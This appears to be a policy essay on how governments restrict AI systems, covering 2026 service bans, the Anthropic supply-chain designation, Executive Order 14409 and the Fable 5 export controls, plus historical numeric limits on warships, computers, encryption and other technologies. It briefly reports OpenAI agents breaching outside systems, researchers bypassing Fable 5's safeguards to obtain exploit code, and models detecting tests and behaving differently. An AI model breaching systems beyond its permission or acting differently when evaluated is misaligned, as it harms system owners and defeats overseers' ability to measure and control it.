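The AI industry entered the midterms with far more money than its opponents. By March, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for one donor in a single election cycle, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns on the ballot measures by about 100 to 1. The group campaigned for restrictions, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the industry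 lost 40 of the 41 contests.

Safety-minded donors also gave money, on a smaller scale. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards. After the election, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that the pro-safety groups had done well.

Those results are weak evidence about AI as an issue. The AP's survey of voters, reported in Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), suggests that Democrats won by wide margins because of inflation, corruption and Donald Trump's unpopularity, so any group that had backed more Republicans would have done badly whatever its position on AI. Campaign groups also tend to support candidates who are already ahead. The ballot measures are a better test of what the spending could achieve, since voters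 decided a single question on each, without party labels.

### From local votes to a national law

Towns that hold referendums on data centres are mostly towns where somebody wants to build one, so the results can overstate support for restrictions elsewhere. In the Ohio towns that voted, restrictions passed with about 76% to 87% of the vote. In an October poll of adults across the state by Ohio Northern University, 55% opposed data centres in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and caps on megawatts. A well-funded campaign could plausibly defeat a 57% majority.

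A vote for a national candidate also covers many issues at once, unlike a vote in a referendum. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a new data centre nearby but still voted for Republican candidates. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won 50% to 45%, a much smaller margin than those for the local restrictions on the same day. In Michigan's Senate race, voters had no supporter of data centres to vote against, because the Republican nominee backed a one-year moratorium and the Democrat who won was also an outspoken critic.

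A town that turns away a data centre can still use every AI product, because the chips are somewhere else. A national cap could deprive the same voters of better models or, under some drafts, of models they already use. Half of the ABC respondents said AI was good for them personally. Change Research asked voters whether they would risk the country's lead over China, but none of these polls asked whether people would give up AI products they use. The University of Maryland's method of presenting both sides would be a good way to find out how many would.

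Legislators can still safely infer from November that they are unlikely to lose their seats for voting to restrict the AI industry. The recalls in Piqua suggest that officials seen as siding with the industry might lose theirs. This makes a cap politically easier to support without creating much demand for one. Legislatures in California and New York had already passed strict AI bills, though Newsom vetoed California's and Hochul had New York's weakened.

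A better test may come from Ohio, where the group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would prohibit large data centres. The vote would be open to millions of people, most of whom have no project planned nearby. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce would have strong reason to oppose the amendment, since its research foundation puts data-centre investment in the state at 40 billion dollars through 2030.

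## Government actions against AI systems

Officials can restrict an AI system without new legislation or a referendum. Since 2023, governments have blocked chatbots, barred robotaxis from freeways, excluded a leading AI company from defence work and forced a new model off the market three days after its launch. They mostly used laws written for other purposes, such as protecting privacy or controlling exports, and none of these actions was based on a model's size.

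### Blocks on named services

| Service and place | What set it off | Legal power | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A data leak, doubts about the legal basis for collecting personal data, no age check | Data protection law | About four weeks |
| DeepSeek's app in Italy, 2025 | Unsatisfactory answers about users' data | Data protection law | Open-ended |
| DeepSeek's app in South Korea, 2025 | Poor disclosure of how it handled users' data | Privacy law | About ten weeks, new downloads only |
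| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people without their consent | Powers to block unlawful online content | Three weeks and twelve days |
| Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways, 2026 | Cars entering closed construction zones | Vehicle permits | In force since 11 November |

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT less than two weeks after a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. To comply, OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy. It restored access in late April 2023, without having to change the model, after it explained its use of personal data more fully, gave people a way to object to that use, and asked users to confirm their age.

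DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, got a longer ban in Italy because it told the authority that European law didn't apply to it. In South Korea it cooperated and suspended new downloads until April, while existing users could keep using the app. Both blocks covered only the company's own service, and anyone with suitable hardware could still run its R1 model because DeepSeek had published the weights. Other governments restricted only their own staff. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), the US Commerce Department and the Navy blocked DeepSeek on government devices, and New York, Texas and other states also restricted it.

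Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users had it alter photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines also blocked it briefly. The three countries restored access after X restricted the editing feature and promised safeguards. The governments objected to one function of the product, which the company could remove without making the underlying model less capable.

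California's order against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, came faster because its cars already needed the state's permission. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The department attached the ban to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (MyNewsLA, 2026).

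Waymo's own attempts to fix the problem did not prevent the ban, because the same fault kept recurring in public view. The company paused freeway rides in several cities after similar incidents in the spring and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited the failure of those corrections, and of an earlier restriction, in explaining the ban. After the order, Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere it offered them. It also recalled about 4,500 cars after 11 entries into closed lanes since the start of October. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) dates three of those entries to 9 November, three days after the company had reduced its cars' exposure to freeway closures.

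The ban ends when Waymo satisfies the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Unlike a capability cap, the ban restricts a system for not being capable enough for the job. Such a restriction can still end a business. Waymo's former rival Cruise lost its California permits for deployment and driverless testing, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis.

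### A supplier the Pentagon called a risk

In early 2026, the US government penalised Anthropic for limiting how the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use its Claude models. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the department and had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. The department wanted permission for "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or use in fully autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared it a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic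 products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic sued over each in a different court. The first, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, a federal judge in California held that the statute didn't cover a company enforcing the usage terms in its contract, and set the designation aside. According to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, the judge also called the designation unlawful retaliation.

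The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of motive.

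Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the designation was still in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It covers defence work, not the whole federal government, and anyone else can still buy Claude. The same reasoning could apply to any major developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Officials could use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). Governments can therefore use strong legal powers over AI companies to weaken safety limits as well as to strengthen them.

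### From Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409

Anthropic took the first step towards review before release in April 2026, when it decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access so that they could repair their own systems first. R&D World reports that in the first month the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, and that Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

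The White House was already considering its own vetting. An early draft of an executive order would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the draft had made review voluntary, with developers offering the government access for up to 90 days. Officials invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the reversal to an overnight campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that would end the United States' lead over China.

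Trump signed the revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It works in several steps:

1. Security agencies build a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
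4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

A further clause rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

Within a few weeks, the review went from mandatory to voluntary, and the voluntary window shrank from 90 days to 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases. He also said the order was meant only for models with a marked jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not for each new version of an existing model. The episode is good evidence that a few industry figures could weaken a federal measure at short notice. It is poorer evidence that they could do the same to a statute, which needs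 approval from many more people than an executive order does.

The order contains something like a capability threshold. The NSA measures a finished or nearly finished model by what it can do, which avoids most of the problems of counting FLOP. But the test covers only one kind of ability, and outsiders cannot know what the threshold is or whether it has changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the order for having one official both set the standard and judge models against it, and for giving no public criteria for trusted partners.

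### Whether the United States now licenses models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a separate power, export controls, to restrict a new Anthropic model. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5, for a small group of security partners, had fewer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

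Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Its later tests support the first point. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic has a stake in this finding, but it names the models, and Commerce Department researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

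Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

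On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, which Sam Altman publicly called "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later, according to press reports. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the order is voluntary in name only, because after what happened to Anthropic, no developer can safely refuse a request. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same case, treating the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as proof that the order created an involuntary system of prior approval.

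ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government was now choosing who got early access. The White House denies this, and an official said that the government does not approve releases by private companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced much of the burden of licensing with few of its protections. Under ordinary licensing, a company that wants to sell a new medicine must apply first, meet published standards and win approval, and it can appeal against a refusal. Anthropic needed no permission to launch Fable 5, and the government acted three days afterwards, so its action in June was closer to a recall. The handling of GPT-5.6 looks much more like prior approval, because OpenAI showed the government its plans, narrowed the launch when asked and widened it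 when officials agreed. There was no published standard in either case. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary lawsuits that companies bring against federal agencies, which leaves little room for appeal.

Federal purchasing gives the government a less visible way to enforce its wishes. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that every leading developer sells to the government or wants to. An agency can award extra points to bidders whose models have gone through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. Main contractors then require the same of their suppliers, including model developers with no government contract. Federal security guidance for cloud computing similarly became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and Congress eventually wrote it into law. Tillipman's account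 of AI is a prediction, but it is based on several precedents, and the process would need no new statute.

There are two reasons to doubt that the system amounts to general licensing. First, although the administration finished the detailed framework in August and kept it secret, The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, says that it exempts models with public weights. An equally capable open model, such as one from a Chinese company, would face no review. Second, a developer with no federal business could decline to take part. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, considers this unlikely because a developer must ask to learn whether its model is covered, and because early access for chosen partners makes participation commercially valuable.

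Critics disagree about whether to loosen the system or make it binding. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* praises the order for rejecting licences but warns that secret benchmarks could still favour established companies. A Just Security article makes the opposite complaint, that a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that doesn't want to take part. Another article on the site notes that the 30 days run before release to trusted partners, not the public, so a covered model could stay with those partners indefinitely. That would come close to capping the capabilities available to the public, while the government and a few companies used the stronger model.

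It seems that the government controlled the release of two companies' models in June and July 2026, and that secrecy still prevents outsiders from knowing whether this has become routine. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

### Two breaches by AI agents

The swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei came to light in July 2026. It had attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers soon criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while the White House worked with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures.

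The breach can't be the reason for the secret framework of early August, because the June order had already set a deadline of 1 August for it. The breach had clearer effects in Congress, where members introduced bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act, and Sanders and Casar used the incident to argue for a ban.

The second breach happened earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, a longer delay than with the first breach. The Australian magazine Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher AI rules. A duty to report incidents is an obvious response to the delay in discovery,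 and it would apply to models of any size.

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market because a researcher had got it to find flaws that weaker models could also find. The department is not known to have issued any comparable order against OpenAI after that company's agents broke into real systems. Part of the reason is that export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a developer that has lost control of its own agents. The law used against Waymo would fit better because it lets officials suspend an operator's permit until the operator corrects a fault, but US federal law has no equivalent permit for running AI agents.

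### What officials restrict, and why size is missing

Officials have restricted services (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok), uses (freeway driving, chatbots on government devices), a supplier (Anthropic in defence work) and access by particular people (Fable 5 and Mythos 5). They usually acted after something visible, such as leaked data, abusive images, a self-driving car among traffic cones or a demonstration that a safeguard had failed. In most cases that have ended, the company changed the product and the restriction was lifted within weeks. Governments that can act this quickly against a named system have less need for a general cap. Companies have little reason to build smaller models if they can get a restriction lifted by adding a filter or an age check.

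This pattern reflects the law as much as officials' preferences. A data protection authority can stop the processing of personal data, and a vehicle department can restrict a permit, but neither has any power over parameter counts or training compute. The absence of size limits so far is therefore weak evidence of what the same officials would do if a legislature gave them that power. The sample is also skewed, because it includes only actions that became news and not quiet requests to developers. The three American actions against frontier developers in 2026 all come from one administration. Two of them affected the same company, which was fighting that administration in court, so they aren't independent evidence of how governments generally behave.

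None of these incidents killed large numbers of people or disabled a country's essential services. Officials who responded to a leak or a trespassing taxi with a narrow, temporary order might respond differently to a disaster, and a dozen mild cases are not enough to predict how.

The government could use its existing powers to come close to banning the development of a model. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. If the Commerce Department applied the same order to a model still in training and kept it in place for months instead of 18 days, the developer would have to finish the work without its foreign employees or stop.

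## Numeric limits on other technologies

No legislature has yet given officials a size limit on AI to enforce, but governments have set numeric limits on warships, computers, encryption software, aircraft, nuclear tests and human embryos. Those cases provide evidence, missing from the AI record, of how engineers, companies and rival states behave once a limit is in force. Some of the limits have not changed for decades, while American officials raised another almost a thousandfold in ten years.

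### Warship tonnage

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. One aim stated in its preamble, reproduced in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), was to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Other warships, except aircraft carriers, were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The treaty also capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and carriers, so that navies could not make up for the size limits by building more of these ships.

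A ship weighs more with full fuel tanks than with empty ones, so the parties had to agree on which weight to count. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, calls tonnage a complicated measurement that needed a consistent standard. The treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or spare boiler water.

Governments told one another the displacement and main dimensions of each battleship or carrier when they began building it, but nobody inspected the ships. Foreign observers could photograph a ship but couldn't weigh it. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British dockyard workers discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Several Japanese cruisers also exceeded the limit.

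The cruiser limit also encouraged navies to build bigger cruisers. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, no navy was willing to build below the treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so the limit started a competition in cruisers of exactly that size. Designers had to fit heavy guns, powerful engines and long range into a fixed weight, and they often reduced the armour to do it. Two of France's early treaty cruisers were "virtually unprotected", according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare.

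The Washington Naval Treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a small carrier, *Ryūjō*, to stay below that threshold. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap by counting carriers of every size. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the new treaty's limit on small carriers' guns.

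A 1936 treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships and cut their largest permitted gun to 14 inches. Its text, in the National Library of New Zealand, returned the gun limit to 16 inches if any of the 1922 signatories stayed out, and Japan did. Japan had already given notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Less than three weeks before the expiry, France began building another battleship beyond its allowance, and dismissed British complaints by pointing to Britain's naval agreement with Germany. In 1937 Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

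The battleship limit held better than the cruiser limit, but few designers had to work under it because the powers had also agreed to build almost no new battleships for most of those years.

### Computer speed

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because they can help a country design nuclear weapons, simulate nuclear tests and manage a battlefield. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a unit similar to FLOP/s. In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). For most buyers, exceeding the threshold only triggered the licence requirement, but the rules amounted to a ban for Iran, North Korea and a few other countries.

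| Year | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000, or 2,000 for military buyers |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 on are for China, Russia and other countries in the same class. Overall, the limit doubled about once a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that had required a licence in 1992.

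Officials based new limits on what the industry was about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000, which the Federal Register (2000) called "a realistic and enforceable control level". Congress had also told the president to consider every military use of the newly permitted machines. *Export Controls* (2000), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, criticized the president's report for covering only 22 of the 172 military applications that a government-sponsored study had found running on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS.

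The limit applied to single machines, so people could get around it by linking uncontrolled computers into clusters. GAO reported that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that people in many countries, including China and India, knew how to build these clusters, though running one well was harder.

Other buyers broke the rules. Russia got 16 IBM computers into the town where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb, and agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre only after two years of negotiation. In January 2002 American inspectors were about 700 visits behind in checking where exported machines had gone. By then, some of those machines were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

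In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS, its formula for calculating computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted low-precision operations, which cheap chips had become good at, and so overstated their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The new formula counts only high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. It multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which specialise in long lists of numbers, and by 0.3 for all other processors. The limit became 0.75 "weighted teraflops", and the department has raised it several times since.

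The new formula rates most clusters as if they were a single machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives the example of a server with four processors, which rates 0.00624. If a buyer links any number of these servers with ordinary network cables, the whole cluster still rates 0.00624. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 processors of the same speed rates about 1.6, more than twice the limit, because Cray connects them with its own network. A cluster of 256 ordinary servers has as many processors but a rating 256 times lower. The Cray would be faster on many problems, but by far less than 256 times. In effect, the department stopped trying to control hardware that anyone could buy.

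The U.S. Commerce Department returned to numeric limits in October 2022 with a rule on AI chips sold to China. The rule set limits on both a chip's speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia made a version of its chip with slower links for the Chinese market. A year later the department rewrote the rule.

### Encryption keys

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a secret string of binary digits, or bits. An attacker with no better method has to try every possible key. There are $2^n$ keys of $n$ bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

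American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so for most of the 1990s the United States let companies freely export only encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape offered a web browser with strong encryption at home and one with weak encryption abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the weak version in eight days using idle computers. In early 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than 250,000 dollars that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At about 90 billion keys a second, that machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds, but it would have needed about $10^{20}$ years to try every 128-bit key.

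Before officials dropped the limit on key length, they allowed longer keys under certain conditions. Late in 1996 the president moved commercial encryption from arms-export law to the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Under the rules that followed, exporters could sell keys of between 40 and 56 bits if they promised to adopt "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key, within two years. Products that already had key recovery faced no limit on length (FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* describes both rules). From the end of 1998, companies could sell 56-bit products to almost anyone and stronger ones to banks, medical organisations and online merchants in 46 countries (Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report*). In January 2000 the department allowed keys of any length, after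 a technical review, for most buyers outside countries it considered sponsors of terrorism.

By then the limit was doing very little to stop the spread of strong encryption. The code for PGP, an American email encryption program, had left the country in printed books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe had scanned the pages back into software. An industry-sponsored study in 1999 found 805 competing products from 35 countries. In 2015, years after the rule ended, researchers found that many browsers and websites still supported the weak export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick them into using it.

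### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency objected to the sonic boom, the thunder-like noise heard on the ground along a supersonic aircraft's path, and not to speed itself. It limited speed because researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms.

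The agency had already tested what people would accept by exposing Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months in 1964. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, residents filed more than 5,000 damage claims, and the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%. Three years later the physicist William Shurcliff founded a campaign against the planned American supersonic airliner, and in 1971 Congress stopped funding the plane. Economists had also doubted that it would ever pay for itself, so the ban is only part of the reason Americans don't hear regular sonic booms.

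A speed limit on aircraft is easy to enforce, since air traffic controllers already track them. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, mostly flew over oceans, and in 1978 the FAA also banned it from causing sonic booms that reached American soil while it was offshore. The limit stayed at Mach 1 for more than fifty years, though manufacturers could apply for permission to exceed it when testing a particular aircraft in a particular area.

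Meanwhile, engineers learned to fly faster than sound with less noise on the ground. At the right speed and altitude, the atmosphere bends the boom upwards before it reaches the ground, as the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated in February 2025. NASA's X-59 uses a very long nose to soften the shock waves. It has reached Mach 1.53 with a thump of about 75 decibels, according to The News International's *NASA's X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida*. The 1973 rule applies to both aircraft just as it did to Concorde.

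President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land. In July 2026 the agency proposed replacing the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure of the sonic boom at the ground. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times the proposed limit. Congress is also considering a bill on supersonic flight, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. Popular Science points out that the agency made its proposal before anyone had tested how communities react to the new aircraft.

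### Nuclear tests and human embryos

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves recorded far away. The rock beneath the main Soviet site carries those waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. *Test ban compliance*, a *Science* article from the 1980s, describes the American preference for measuring with instruments close to the explosion. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two governments finally measured tests at each other's sites, which led them to ratify the treaty in December 1990. The National Academies report that this cooperation also settled the long dispute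 over how to convert seismic magnitude into yield.

The other limit is on embryo research. Since 1990, British law has forbidden scientists to grow a human embryo for more than 14 days after fertilisation, or past the appearance of the primitive streak, an early sign of the body's layout, if that comes sooner. Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee behind the rule, defended the number for its simplicity, saying that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). A regulator licenses the laboratories, which keep records. For decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long, but scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days only because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

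The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its 14-day guideline for human embryo research in 2021 (Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021)). Britain's regulator now recommends a limit of 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The British limit doesn't cover the embryo-like structures that researchers have learned to grow from stem cells.

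| Limit | How officials checked it | Main way around it | What happened to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships: 35,000 tons, or 10,000 for cruisers | Governments reported new battleships and carriers to each other | False figures, ships just below a definition | Unchanged until the treaty expired in 1936 |
| Computers: 195 MTOPS in 1992 | Licences, some visits to buyers | Clusters, illegal resale | Raised to 190,000, then a new measure in 2006 |
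| Encryption: 40 bits | Licences and technical reviews | Foreign products, printed code | 56 bits in 1998, largely lifted in 2000 |
| Civil flight over land: Mach 1 | Air traffic control | Ocean routes | Unchanged since 1973, repeal proposed |
| Nuclear tests: 150 kilotons | Seismic waves, later instruments on site | None proved | Unchanged |
| Embryos: 14 days | Licences and laboratory records | Embryo-like structures | Unchanged in Britain, 28 days proposed |

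### Harms and their stand-ins

Key length almost directly measures what the intelligence agencies cared about, because it determines how much work an eavesdropper has to do. Tonnage was a good measure of a battleship's cost, which the countries that signed the 1922 naval treaty wanted to reduce, but a poorer measure of its fighting power. Computer speed was a less direct measure of the ability to develop nuclear weapons. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and a convincing simulation of a modern bomb also needs data from real tests, which governments keep secret.

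Training compute can stand in for a model's abilities because it contributes to them, much as an aircraft's speed contributes to its sonic boom, though engineers can weaken both relationships. Parameter count is a worse stand-in, since mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The FAA's reasoning for its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land is still the best precedent for a compute cap. When nobody can say how much of a harm is acceptable or reliably control it, a regulator can ban something easy to measure that causes it.

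The speed limit stood in for a limit on noise, so it gave manufacturers no reward for building a quieter aircraft. A plain compute cap would likewise give a developer no credit for making a large model safe. The FAA could propose a better rule only after it had a unit for the harm and measurements of the effects of a sonic boom at 0.11 pounds per square foot. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. Capability tests come closest, but models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring aircraft noise.

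If a cap counts all training, competing developers might cut back on safety training, as navies cut back on cruiser armour under the naval treaty, because any operation used to make a model safer can't be used to make it more capable. A government could exempt safety training, as the naval treaty exempted fuel, but the same exercise often makes a model both more useful and better behaved, and developers would label as much training as they could as safety. The separate fine-tuning ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty wouldn't solve this, since safety training would still share that budget with other fine-tuning.

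### Whether progress outran the number

Computers and codebreaking machines improved so fast that their limits became pointless or harmful within a few years, and officials raised them. Supporters of an AI cap need officials to keep lowering it instead, and the closest precedents for that are discouraging. The 1936 naval treaty reduced the maximum size of battleship guns, but the reduction lapsed almost immediately. The 1996 treaty that would lower the limit on nuclear tests from 150 kilotons to zero is still not in force, and the United States has signed but not ratified it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2025).

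Delays in updating a limit also matter. Under the 1998 defence act, a new notification level for computer exports took effect only 180 days after the president reported to Congress. Lawmakers later cut the wait to 60 days. In 180 days, AI algorithms become about 1.7 times as efficient by the slowest estimate cited earlier and 7.5 times by the fastest.

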